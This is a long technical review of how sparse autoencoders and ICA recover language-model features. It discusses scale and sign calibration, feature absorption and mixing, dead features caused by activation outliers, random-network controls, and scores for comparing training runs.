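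An analyst can use this step to give an SAE feature a unit and a sign. If the feature's average strength is 0.2 without the concept and 7.2 with it, one step is 7 units. Dividing every strength by 7 converts it to steps, so a strength of 14 becomes two steps. If the average falls when the concept is present, the divisor is negative, and dividing by it flips the feature's sign. An analyst can't determine from yes-or-no labels whether the concept is twice as intense at two steps as at one. That requires graded labels, such as ratings of how positive a review is.

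The labels must also separate concepts that occur together. Suppose the first concept adds (1, 0) and the second adds (1, 1), and the second is present in 80% of the sentences that contain the first and in 20% of the others. The average activation with the first concept minus the average without it is then (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 1) = (1.6, 0.6), which has the wrong direction and is too long. Least-squares regression on both labels recovers the two vectors, but it cannot help with a concept that nobody has labelled. Makelov and colleagues recommend regression in general and could use simple averages only because their attributes were independent.

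To compare the size of edits across dictionaries, they give each contribution a weight, which is its inner product with the whole reconstruction, leaving out the offset, divided by the squared length of that reconstruction. In the two-dimensional example, the contributions to R are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and their weights are 6/10 and 4/10. The weights always add up to 1, unlike the squared lengths of the contributions, and they do not change when a component is rescaled or flipped. A weight can be negative, but almost all of those in the study lay between 0 and 1. By this measure, the most successful SAE edits changed more of the activation than the edits with labelled vectors did.

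An SAE can also be trained with supervision. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They added a loss that aligns SAE features with labelled concepts, such as "actor" as the subject. They scored each feature by the probability that it activates more strongly on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. Across six models, the supervised SAEs scored between 97.3% and 99.99%, and ordinary TopK SAEs between 72.5% and 97.9%. Both kinds reconstructed the activations about equally well.

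That score tests a feature's sign but not its size. Reversing the feature would turn 99% into about 1%, while multiplying all its strengths by 10 would leave their order, and so the score, unchanged. Supervision sets a unit for the strengths if the loss pushes them towards 1 when the concept is present, but not if the loss only rewards higher strengths when it is present.

Zhang and McCoy also constructed SAEs from a model in which each word is either present or absent in each position. These SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average, compared with 98% for the trained SAEs. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the trained SAEs did better because they can give each feature a continuous weight. If so, giving each feature a fixed size leaves slightly more variance unexplained, even in sentences where nothing obviously varies by degree.

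### The effect on the output as a unit

An analyst could also measure a component by its effect on the model's output. In the task with the two names, Makelov and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. It averages about 3.3 in GPT-2 Small, so the correct name is typically about 27 times as likely. One unit of a component could then be the amount that changes this difference by 1. The atom's length doesn't affect this measurement, because the later layers respond to the component's contribution.

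Measuring vectors by their effect would not always give the same result as measuring their length. One attention head in layer 10, a part of the model that moves information between positions, holds information about both names in its query, the vector that determines which positions the head attends to. The vectors for the name that occurs once are slightly longer, but removing either name's information changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

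The signs can also differ. In this query, information about the name "Mary" lowers the head's attention to "Mary". The presence of "Mary" would therefore be positive if the sign were chosen from labels, but negative if it were chosen from the effect on attention to that word. Neither rule is mistaken, since both refer to something real outside the dictionary.

To serve as a unit, the effect should double when the amount added doubles. Several parts of a language model prevent this, including RMSNorm. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the analyst adds a component at right angles to it. After division by the new length, 10 units of the component become 0.71 and 20 units become 0.89, so the second 10 units add only about a quarter as much as the first. If the activation has length 100, the first 10 units become only 0.10.

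Thresholds can block the effect of a small addition. If a ReLU neuron has a pre-activation of −3, adding 2 leaves its output at 0, while adding 4 raises it to 1. In attention, the effect of changing the query depends on the key, because the head multiplies the two together. Doubling a component in the query doubles its part of the attention score if the key stays the same, but quadruples it if the matching component in the key also doubles.

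The measured effect of a component also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the correct one from 50% to 73%, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases the probability only from 95% to 98%. The network can also compensate for a removed component, so the measured effect of removing it may be close to zero even if the model normally relies on it. Makelov and colleagues note that backup heads take over part of this task when other heads fail, which makes it hard to interpret changes to one part at a time.

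An analyst can avoid some of these problems by using the slope of the effect for small changes around the component's usual strength. But this slope only describes the effect near that strength, so it can be zero just below a threshold. It can also change sign between contexts. A curve of the effect at several amounts, within the range found in ordinary text, is more informative than a single number.

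Zhang and McCoy tested the effect of predicted vectors at one scale, their natural size. They used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. They ran the model on only one of the two sentences and constructed the other activation by applying the difference predicted from the labels, for instance between "actor" and "linguist" as the subject. In the language model OLMo-2-13B, the effects of constructed and real patches had a correlation of 0.9998 across all layers and token positions. Agreement is easy at the many positions where patching has little effect, but the typical error was also only about 0.001. The vector predicted from the labels therefore had nearly the right effect at its natural size. Defining a unit of scale would also require knowing the effect of other sizes, such as half or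 twice that vector, which this test doesn't show.

### A graded signal before fitting

Stored activations are the natural place to test how methods such as ICA or SAE training treat the size of a signal. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar test by removing a known signal. In the query of the same layer 10 head, their SAEs found features for many names that occur once but for few that occur twice. They suspected that the slightly longer vectors for the names that occur once hid the shorter vectors for the repeated names. So they subtracted increasing fractions of the longer vectors from the activations and trained SAEs on the results. The more they subtracted, the more features the SAEs found for the repeated names. A simple artificial model with random directions showed a similar effect.

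This experiment shows that the size of one component affects whether an SAE finds another. It does not show whether the strengths the SAE returns are correct, because the researchers counted a feature as found based on which inputs activated it, regardless of how strongly.

To test the strengths, an analyst could choose a vector b of length 1 and a random 1% of the inputs, then add 2b, 4b or 8b to each of them with equal probability. The analyst would then fit a new dictionary and find the component whose write direction is closest to b. Comparing that component's strengths with the true amounts of 2, 4 or 8 would help identify the kind of error.

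| What happened to the signal | Strengths for 2, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|
| An SAE with atoms of length 1 recovered it exactly | 2, 4, 8 |
| An L1 penalty removed a constant 0.1 | 1.9, 3.9, 7.9 |
| The read direction and atom share one direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to b | 1.8, 3.6, 7.2 |
| The encoder has a threshold of 3 | 0, 4, 8 |
| ICA recovered it and gave it unit variance | 3.8, 7.6, 15.2 above the "off" level |

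These values assume no noise and no overlap with other components. If the rows were normalised, as in ICA Lens, the ICA values would no longer be proportional to the inserted amounts.

Several controls would make the test more useful. Fitting a second dictionary to the unchanged activations would show whether the signal had displaced or altered other components, which is a risk because longer vectors can hide shorter ones. Repeating the fit would separate the effect of the signal from ordinary variation between training runs. Adding −b to some other inputs would show whether the method returns one signed component or two opposite ones. The analyst should also vary how often the signal occurs and how much b overlaps with existing atoms, since shrinkage depends on overlap.

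The result would show how the method treats signals like the inserted one. It would not give the unit of any component already there, because a separately added source cannot calibrate the others in ICA. Makelov and colleagues raise a related doubt that features researchers inject by hand into a real model may lack crucial properties of the model's own features. For example, a random signal is unrelated to the text, while real features occur in particular contexts and together with one another.

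To calibrate an existing component, the analyst needs to add a signal that the same component picks up, like the astronomers' artificial source. The step from "absent" to "present" in a labelled data set is a good candidate, because its length comes from the network's own activations and not from the dictionary. The analyst could add half the step, the whole step and twice the step to activations that lack the concept, and fit the dictionary to the real and artificial cases together. If one feature responds to both kinds of case, and responds as strongly to a whole step as to a typical real case, the half and double steps show how its response changes with the size of the signal. If the artificial cases get a feature of their own, the step has failed as a calibration signal, perhaps because it contains traces of other concepts that tend to occur with the labelled one.

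## Are activations independent and sparse enough for recovery?

A calibration signal can correct a component's unit and sign only if the method has found the right direction. The recovery theorems for ICA and sparse dictionaries depend on five main assumptions about how a network builds its activations.

| Assumption | Which method relies on it | What goes wrong if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed directions times strengths | Both | No single strength measures the feature |
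| At most one strength is Gaussian | ICA | The Gaussian components can rotate among themselves |
| Strengths are independent | ICA and some dictionary theorems | Directions tilt, and strengths depend on which other features are present |
| Features occur in varied combinations | Sparse dictionaries | A feature merges with those that accompany it |
| Few features are active at once | Sparse dictionaries | Strengths shrink or vanish |

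Researchers can't check these assumptions directly because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Instead, they look for signs of failure in real networks and test the methods on artificial data whose features they chose.

### Linear sums and the offset

Some experiments support the linear-sum assumption. For example, Zhang and McCoy used dictionaries with one fixed vector per word and position, but covered only sentences built from a simple template.

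Other features don't fit on one line. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that found circular representations of some concepts. Suppose a network represents the time of year as an angle θ on a circle. The activation is still a sum of two directions, cos θ × (1, 0) + sin θ × (0, 1), but their strengths are dependent because the squares always add up to 1. If all angles are equally common, any other pair of perpendicular axes describes the circle just as well, so ICA has no basis for choosing a pair. An SAE could instead place many atoms around the circle. A high strength would then mean that the angle is close to the atom's, not that the concept is intense.

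Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite evidence that SAE reconstruction errors may be nonlinear. If so, part of the error is not made up of linear features that a larger dictionary would find.

The constant offset in the sum can cause problems even when the rest of the model is correct. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on different networks. They found almost no dead features on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. They attribute the difference to outliers, which are activation entries that have a large, nearly constant value on every input.

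If w is a feature's read direction and μ is the mean activation, the pre-activation at the start of training is

w·μ + w·(x − μ)

and only the second term depends on the input. Suppose one entry of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A read direction with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets about +10 from it on every input, so the feature is always active. With a weight of −0.01, it gets −10 and the feature never activates. Flipping a dead feature would therefore produce one that is always on, and neither version says much about the input.

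Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers by γ, the length of the mean activation divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Their formula predicts that a fraction Φ(−4.26/γ) of features start out dead because their pre-activations are negative on all of 100,000 inputs, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This fraction is about 0.001% for γ = 1, 30% for γ = 8 and 42% for γ = 20. More features die in a TopK SAE because it keeps only the k largest pre-activations and theirs are never among them. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from negative pre-activations and 0.89 with deaths from missing the top k.

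Training can revive these dead features, but slowly, because the SAE first has to learn the mean as its offset. Starting the offset at the centre of the data avoids the problem. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of features that were dead before training from 98% to under 5%. On artificial data, it raised the average best cosine similarity with the true directions from 0.38 to 0.97. In Evo1, a model of genomes, four of the 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of features were dead before training even with this change. Whitening the activations, as ICA does, revived them.

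Outliers are therefore a problem with how some SAEs start training, not evidence against the linear model. They also matter less for language models, since Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tested. ICA avoids the problem because it subtracts the mean before fitting.

### Non-Gaussian strengths

Non-Gaussianity is well supported, since Liu and Han found directions with high kurtosis in all three of their language models. But high kurtosis alone would not prove that there are components to find. If activations formed a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and a random 10% of them were made ten times as long, every direction would have an excess kurtosis of about 22. No direction would differ from any other, so ICA would have nothing to recover. Such variation in length doesn't explain Liu and Han's results, because they gave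 every activation the same length before fitting and still found random directions to be close to Gaussian. Their results don't show whether the strengths along the high-kurtosis directions are independent.

### Features that imply one another

Language gives many reasons to doubt that features are independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the activation at the token "Canada" might contain features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A feature for country names and one for nouns can't be independent if every country name is a noun.

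ICA's output can hide this dependence because whitening makes the returned strengths uncorrelated even when the true strengths are correlated. If two true strengths have a correlation of 0.5, ICA cannot recover both exactly. If it divides the error equally between them, each returned strength has a correlation of at most 0.97 with the true one. That may be accurate enough to label the features, but each returned strength depends partly on the other feature.

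Sparse dictionaries have a different problem when one feature implies another. Suppose "dog" has the direction (1, 0) and "golden retriever" has the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Every retriever is also a dog, so the activation is (1, 0) for other dogs and (1, 1) for retrievers. Two dictionaries describe these activations exactly:

| Input | Strengths with the true atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Strengths with the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 |
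|---|---|---|
| Another dog | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A golden retriever | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

The wrong dictionary needs only one active atom for a retriever, and its strengths add up to less, so a penalty on the number of active features and an L1 penalty both favour it. Researchers call this absorption, because the retriever atom has absorbed the dog feature. The dog atom still points in the right direction, but its strength on retrievers has fallen from 1 to 0, which no calibration factor can correct. The retriever atom is 45 degrees off the true retriever direction, and adding it to an activation would also add "dog".

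When one feature implies another, the requirement for varied combinations also fails. The uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues needs, for each feature, two sets of active features that share only that feature. Every set that contains "golden retriever" also contains "dog", so the argument identifies the plane that contains both features' directions but not the line for "golden retriever" within it. "Dog" can still meet the condition, because other dogs occur in other contexts.

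### Too few active features

Weaker dependence can also tilt an atom if the SAE has to use fewer features than the data contain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so inputs contained two on average. One of them, the shared feature, tended to occur with each of the other four (correlation 0.4). A BatchTopK SAE that used two features per input on average learned all five directions.

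The researchers then set the average to 1.8 and started the SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the shared feature. They gained a negative component instead when the correlation was −0.4, and neither when it was 0.

An example with two features, A and B, shows why the error falls. Their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE can use only one atom per input. A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and the rest contain neither. With the correct atom for A, the average squared error is 0.4, because the SAE leaves out B whenever both occur. With the tilted atom (0.83, 0.55), the error is 0.154. The tilt also changes the reported strength of A, which is 0.83 when A occurs alone and 1.39 when B is present, although the true strength is 1 in both cases.

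This calculation fixes B's atom at (0, 1). In these data B never occurs without A, just as every retriever is a dog, so an SAE that could move B's atom to (1, 1)/√2 would have no error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for any number of features, that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error when some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use. Their proof assumes an SAE without an offset, where tilting an atom towards another feature reduces the error if that feature occurs alongside the atom's own but has no active atom to represent it. This holds whether or not the two features are correlated, so the proof does not explain why the experiment showed no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at −0.4.

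A learned offset could explain both. Suppose B is present on half of all inputs and the SAE never uses a separate atom for it, so the offset supplies B's average, (0, 0.5). A has strength 1 when present, and the SAE encodes and decodes it with the same unit-length atom. The atom that minimises the squared error on inputs containing A depends on how often B is also present.

| Share of A's inputs that also contain B | Best atom for A | Strength of A without B | Strength of A with B |
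|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.94, 0.33) | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| 50%, the same as elsewhere | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | (0.94, −0.33) | 1.11 | 0.78 |

A positive correlation tilts the atom towards B, and a negative one tilts it away. In both cases, the measured strength of A varies by about 40% depending on whether B is present, even though A has not changed. Rescaling the atom would not help, because A would need different factors with and without B.

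The tilt also affects steering. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely occur together. Adding the feature's atom to an activation would then also subtract "Harry Potter", and the result may be unlike any activation the model produces on ordinary text. They suspect this is one reason steering with SAE features often gives disappointing results.

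A larger artificial model had 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active features learned the true features exactly, even though they were randomly correlated. With 18 active features, many atoms were still correct but others were mixtures. With 5, every atom was affected, especially those for common features. The SAE trained with 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features, so a researcher who compared the two at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary. SAEs that started with 20 active features and ended with 11 learned the correct atoms, but those that started with 2 kept many wrong ones.

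For a real language model, nobody knows the right number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, because atoms that contain the same extra feature become more alike. In the artificial model, this average was lowest at 11 active features. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As they reduced the number of active features, the average began to rise sharply at around 200. Classifiers that recognised concepts from a few SAE features also worked best at around 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed use fewer than 100.

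The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very sparse SAEs mix features in real models, but weaker evidence for the figure of 200. The similarity measure assumes that the true directions are nearly perpendicular, but related concepts may have similar directions. On one Gemma layer, the measure had a broad, shallow minimum, and the researchers recommend it mainly for ruling out numbers that are too low. There may also be no single right number. On another Gemma layer, some atoms seemed cleaner with 750 active features than with 200, while others seemed more mixed.

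### Strengths that shrink or vanish

Allowing more active features does not help when their contributions cancel. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE that reads and writes each feature with the same vector and has no biases or L1 penalty. They assume independent, non-negative strengths and true directions that form opposite pairs or regular polygons. The true directions then minimise the reconstruction error, but the recovered strengths can still be wrong.

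Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. It rebuilds the activation perfectly, but the weakest feature now looks like the strongest. This differs from the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, because the opposite features have cancelled 0.8 of each other and no encoder could recover that amount from the activation. The network's later layers could not recover it either, since they receive the same activation.

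In another of their examples, three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the three directions sum to zero. Subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would also describe it exactly. The SAE's encoder does not recover even these strengths, because it computes each one separately without correcting for the overlap between the two active features.

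Both problems disappear when only one feature is present at a time, provided that no two true directions have a positive inner product. Cui and colleagues prove that as features become extremely rare, the true directions remain optimal and the SAE returns the correct strengths. If the SAE has as many atoms as there are features, this solution is also unique except for the order of the atoms. As usual, the strengths are correct only if the true directions are defined to have length 1.

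The researchers also propose a partial remedy, which gives some entries of the activation more weight in the reconstruction error. On artificial data with many active features, this brought the strengths closer to the true ones. On Pythia-160M, it raised the score of automatically written feature labels by 3.8 percentage points on average, but this doesn't show that the strengths became more accurate.

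### A benchmark with known features

Many features can be active at once even if each is rare. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active on about 0.2% of inputs on average, but each input contains about 34 active features. This is far from the limit of one active feature at a time, in which Cui and colleagues guarantee recovery.

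The data combine three complications:

- **Correlation:** some features tend to occur together, and others tend not to.
- **Hierarchy:** 10,880 features form 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, two children of the same parent never occur together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's.
- **Crowding:** the directions overlap, because there are many more features than dimensions. On average, a feature's closest neighbour has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

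About two thirds of the features are children that never occur without their parent. The variety condition of Nelson and colleagues fails for these features, as it did for the golden retriever.

Reading a feature with its own true direction would give a typical error of more than 20% in its strength because of crowding. The activations have an average length of 28, so the inner product of an activation with an unrelated direction is typically about 28/√768, or 1, while most strengths are around 4 or 5. A read direction that cancels the most common overlaps could do better, but 768 dimensions are too few to cancel all of them.

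Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 atoms, and matched every atom to its closest true feature. They scored each match with F1, which is 1 when the atom is active on exactly the inputs that contain the feature. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Supervised classifiers, which used labels to learn a separate read direction for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The information was therefore present in the activations, and a single read direction and threshold per feature were nearly enough to extract it, but the SAEs had not learned the right directions and thresholds.

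Reconstruction was again a misleading measure of atom quality. A matching pursuit SAE, which picks features one by one and subtracts each contribution before picking the next, explained the most variance but had poor atoms. When the researchers increased crowding by reducing the number of dimensions, it explained even more variance while its atoms became worse. Stronger correlations had a similar but milder effect across designs, with more variance explained and slightly lower F1 scores.

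When feature strengths varied more from input to input, feature directions were easier to find but F1 scores were lower. A feature that is sometimes very strong stands out, but on inputs where it is weak, the SAE cannot easily separate it from the overlap of other features.

### Sparse output without sparse causes

An SAE is designed to return sparse strengths, so sparse output is not evidence that the network combines a few features at a time. A good fit can also be misleading. For example, if the strengths along one direction follow a bell curve, they have no clusters. Yet replacing every value above the mean with the average of the upper half, and every value below it with the average of the lower half, explains 64% of the variance. In a dictionary, these two groups would be two opposite atoms, with exactly one active on each input.

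Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made control networks by replacing the trained weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random ones, in some cases keeping the trained token embeddings. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations of both the trained and the random models. A language model then described each sampled feature, and they tested whether the description was good enough to identify the tokens that activated it.

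On the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Reconstruction quality was also similar in many settings. The gap was wider for small models. As a further control, the researchers gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that the labels for the random networks worked because the same token always entered the network as the same vector. An SAE can describe such activations well with features that each respond to one token.

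Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens, and the results support this explanation. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

Random networks may have sparse activations because they preserve sparsity in their input. If the input is Dz, where the columns of D are write directions and z holds the sparse strengths, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z. This changes the write directions and their lengths but not the strengths. Random layers may also create structure that looks sparse. In an experiment with a small, random two-layer network, SAEs described the outputs from sparse data and Gaussian data almost equally well, although they had described the sparse inputs much better than the Gaussian inputs.

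These results do not show that the sparse model is false. In the first case, an SAE that recovered z from a random network would describe the data correctly. But the features would come from the text, not from anything the network had learned, so their strengths would not measure a learned concept.

### The case that the assumptions hold well enough

Correlation alone does not prevent recovery. In both of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller models, SAEs found every direction among correlated features when they had the right number of active features. JumpReLU SAEs also settled near that number on their own for a wide range of penalties. But these models had perpendicular features and no hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* added hierarchy and crowding, and no SAE design recovered its features perfectly with any number of active features tested.

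Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the SAEs fall short because of their training and design, not because the linear representation hypothesis is false, since the benchmark's data satisfy the hypothesis by construction. The supervised classifiers' high scores support this conclusion for the artificial data, but it applies to language models only to the extent that the data resemble real activations. The researchers note that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from real SAEs, such as the Matryoshka design's strong features and poor reconstruction, but they acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include. Their SAEs also had only a quarter as many atoms as there were features, which makes mixing more likely. They regard this as realistic because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has atoms.

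Heap and colleagues likewise do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The spread over tokens differs between trained and random networks, although the label scores did not show this, and they cite two earlier studies in which SAEs distinguished the two kinds of network. One study used single-layer networks, and the other used networks trained on chess games, where useful concepts may not be rare the way particular words are, so a random network would have less sparse structure to pass on.

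These replies are more convincing for directions and labels than for strengths. For example, a dog feature that does not activate on golden retrievers can have exactly the right direction and a label that is correct whenever it is active, but its strength is still 0 on some inputs that contain a dog.

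## Would the usual tests notice an error of scale or sign?

On artificial data, researchers know the true atoms and strengths, so they could check the scale and sign of every component directly. But the score they report most often is designed to ignore both.

### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the atoms of two dictionaries agree. The analyst pairs each atom of one dictionary with a different atom of the other, computes the absolute cosine similarity of each pair, and averages the results. For a pair of atoms a and b, the absolute cosine is

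|a·b| / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest average. The second dictionary can be the true one or one from another training run. Despite its name, this version of the MCC doesn't correlate the components' strengths or use them in any other way.

Song and colleagues took the score from ICA research. They wanted to know whether two dictionaries are the same up to order and a non-zero factor for each atom, which is all the uniqueness theorems guarantee. Dividing by the atoms' lengths removes the size of the factor, and taking the absolute value removes its sign.

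In the earlier calibration example, the true atoms were (1, 0) and (1, 1), and a run returned (−2, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). The cosines are −1 and 1, so the MCC, which averages their absolute values, is 1. Without the absolute value, the average would be 0. The contributions in that example were correct, but the MCC would also be 1 if the encoder returned strengths of 20 and 0 on the activation R = (3, 1), which would give the wrong contributions. An otherwise correct dictionary with thousands of atoms would also have an MCC of 1 if every length were wrong and half the signs were flipped.

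### Which scores keep the sign?

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use absolute cosines to compute the MCC between an SAE's atoms and the true directions. Tang and colleagues also take absolute values, but they compare read directions with the true directions and keep the best match for each true feature. Their formula is an inner product, which equals a cosine only if the learned read directions have length 1. Nelson and colleagues' paper on identifiable SAEs and Jedryszek and Crook's *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) use absolute cosines to compare training runs.

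Other comparisons of training runs take sign into account. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both count two features as the same if the cosine of their atoms is at least 0.7. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) uses the same threshold for both atoms and read directions, and its definition does not take the absolute value of the cosine.

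Taking the absolute value of the cosine makes sense for ICA and AbsTopK, where the sign is arbitrary, but less sense for an SAE with non-negative strengths because, as Bal showed, an atom that points the opposite way cannot represent the same feature. A signed cosine solves that problem but still doesn't depend on the atom's length.

### What repeated training runs show

Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on activations from layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using three random seeds for each design. TopK SAEs reached an MCC of about 0.80 between runs. Agreement averaged 0.51 for the features active least often and 0.96 for those active most often. Pairs of features with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated this similarity from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those below 0.12 averaged 1.7.

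Paulo and Belrose were more pessimistic. They count a feature as shared if matching by atoms and matching by read directions both pair it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of features were shared between two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% between two with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in no other run.

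The 0.80 and the 42% don't necessarily conflict, because one is an average and the other is a share above a threshold. The average can be 0.80 even if only a third of the pairs exceed 0.7. Song and colleagues' published breakdown of pairs raises this minimum to about 48% for the atoms alone, but a further requirement on read directions could lower the share again.

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries get larger and rises with longer training. Song and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, which should have raised agreement, but trained them on 500 million tokens instead of 8 billion, which should have lowered it. They also chose the settings that gave each design its highest MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

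The two papers also disagree about which design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more shared features with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M. The choice of score could explain the disagreement. For example, an SAE with half its pairs at a cosine of 1 and the rest at 0.2 has an average of 0.6, and half its pairs pass the threshold. An SAE with all its pairs at 0.69 has a higher average, but none of them pass. Without both scores for the same SAEs, we can't tell whether this is the reason.

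Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared weights of SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. They computed several scores for the same SAEs, and the scores led to opposite conclusions. Both rows of the table are for SAEs with atoms of length 1.

| Training | Average best cosine | Atoms with a match above 0.7 | Live features shared, by the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight penalty | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
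| Weight penalty | 0.386 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

The penalty made the runs less alike on the first two scores but much more alike on the third, which also requires the read directions to agree.

On TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that recurred across runs from under 2% to about 35%. Part of this increase comes from having fewer live features, since only 1,699 of the 16,384 stayed live under the penalty with 40 active features per input. The number of recurring features rose from at most 330 to about 600.

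Without the penalty, the average best cosine on Pythia-70M was at most 0.32, where random directions would give about 0.18. Several atoms can share a match under this score, so it can't be lower than an MCC for the same atoms. The gap between 0.32 and the 0.80 of Song and colleagues must therefore come from the models or the training, not from the difference between scores.

The weight penalty could also cause an error of scale that would not show up in any of these scores. Because the atoms have a fixed length, the penalty acts only on the read directions. It favours shorter ones, which would lower the strengths but leave the cosines unchanged.

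### Do the strengths agree as well?

Nelson and colleagues compared the strengths as well as the atoms. After matching the atoms of two runs, they computed the overlap of the active features, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. They also computed the length of the difference between the two sets of strengths and divided it by the average length of a set. The results for Pythia-160M are below.

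| SAE | Agreement of atoms | Overlap of active features | Difference in strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| AbsTopK with a penalty on overlapping atoms | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| The same with a five-step encoder | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

The TopK figure of 0.813 is close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues found for the same model. But an overlap of 0.398 means that only about 23 of the 40 features active on an input were the same in both runs. If all the features had been equally strong, the difference would have been about 0.93. It was 0.492, which suggests that the runs differed mainly in their weak features.

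The first and last rows have similar scores for atoms and overlap, but the strengths differ much more in the first row. Agreement between dictionaries is therefore a poor guide to agreement between strengths. Nelson and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that strengths are unstable, but Paulo and Belrose compared weights and did not measure strengths.

Some of the disagreement comes from the encoder. On artificial data with unrelated atoms, AbsTopK dictionaries from different runs agreed closely, but the strengths differed by 0.557. Keeping the same dictionaries but computing the strengths with orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects atoms one at a time, reduced the difference to 0.176.

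The difference in strengths does depend on scale, because every atom has length 1. If one run returned half the strengths of the other, the atoms and active features would agree perfectly, but the difference would be about 0.5. The difference doesn't depend on arbitrary signs, because the researchers align them first. Like any comparison between runs, it can't reveal an error common to both, such as the same L1 shrinkage.

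*Beyond SAEs* (2026) instead reports the correlation between the strengths of matched atoms. Negating one set of strengths changes the sign of the correlation, but multiplying the set by a positive number or adding a constant to it has no effect. For example, strengths of 2, 4 and 8 have a correlation of 1 with 1, 2 and 4, and also with 1.9, 3.9 and 7.9.

A test of contributions avoids both the arbitrary units and the blind spot for size. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature's contribution from the activations of an image network, then separately removed that of its match from another run. A pair passes if the squared difference between the two effects on the network's output is at most 25% of the squared size of the first effect. Li also computes the same error at the layer where the removal takes place. For atoms of length 1, this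 error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of the two atoms, ρ is the cosine of their strengths across inputs, and r is the overall size of the second feature's strengths relative to the first's. An error in the size of the contribution raises the result. If the directions and the pattern of strengths match perfectly, the error is (1 − r)², so a pair passes at the layer only if r is between 0.5 and 1.5. This is a loose limit, since it allows strengths that are 50% too low.

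The formula also shows that the usual threshold for atoms is lenient. The error is at least 1 − c²ρ² for any r, so two atoms can pass at the layer only if cρ is at least 0.87. Atoms with a cosine of 0.7 can't pass, although most of the studies above would count them as the same feature.

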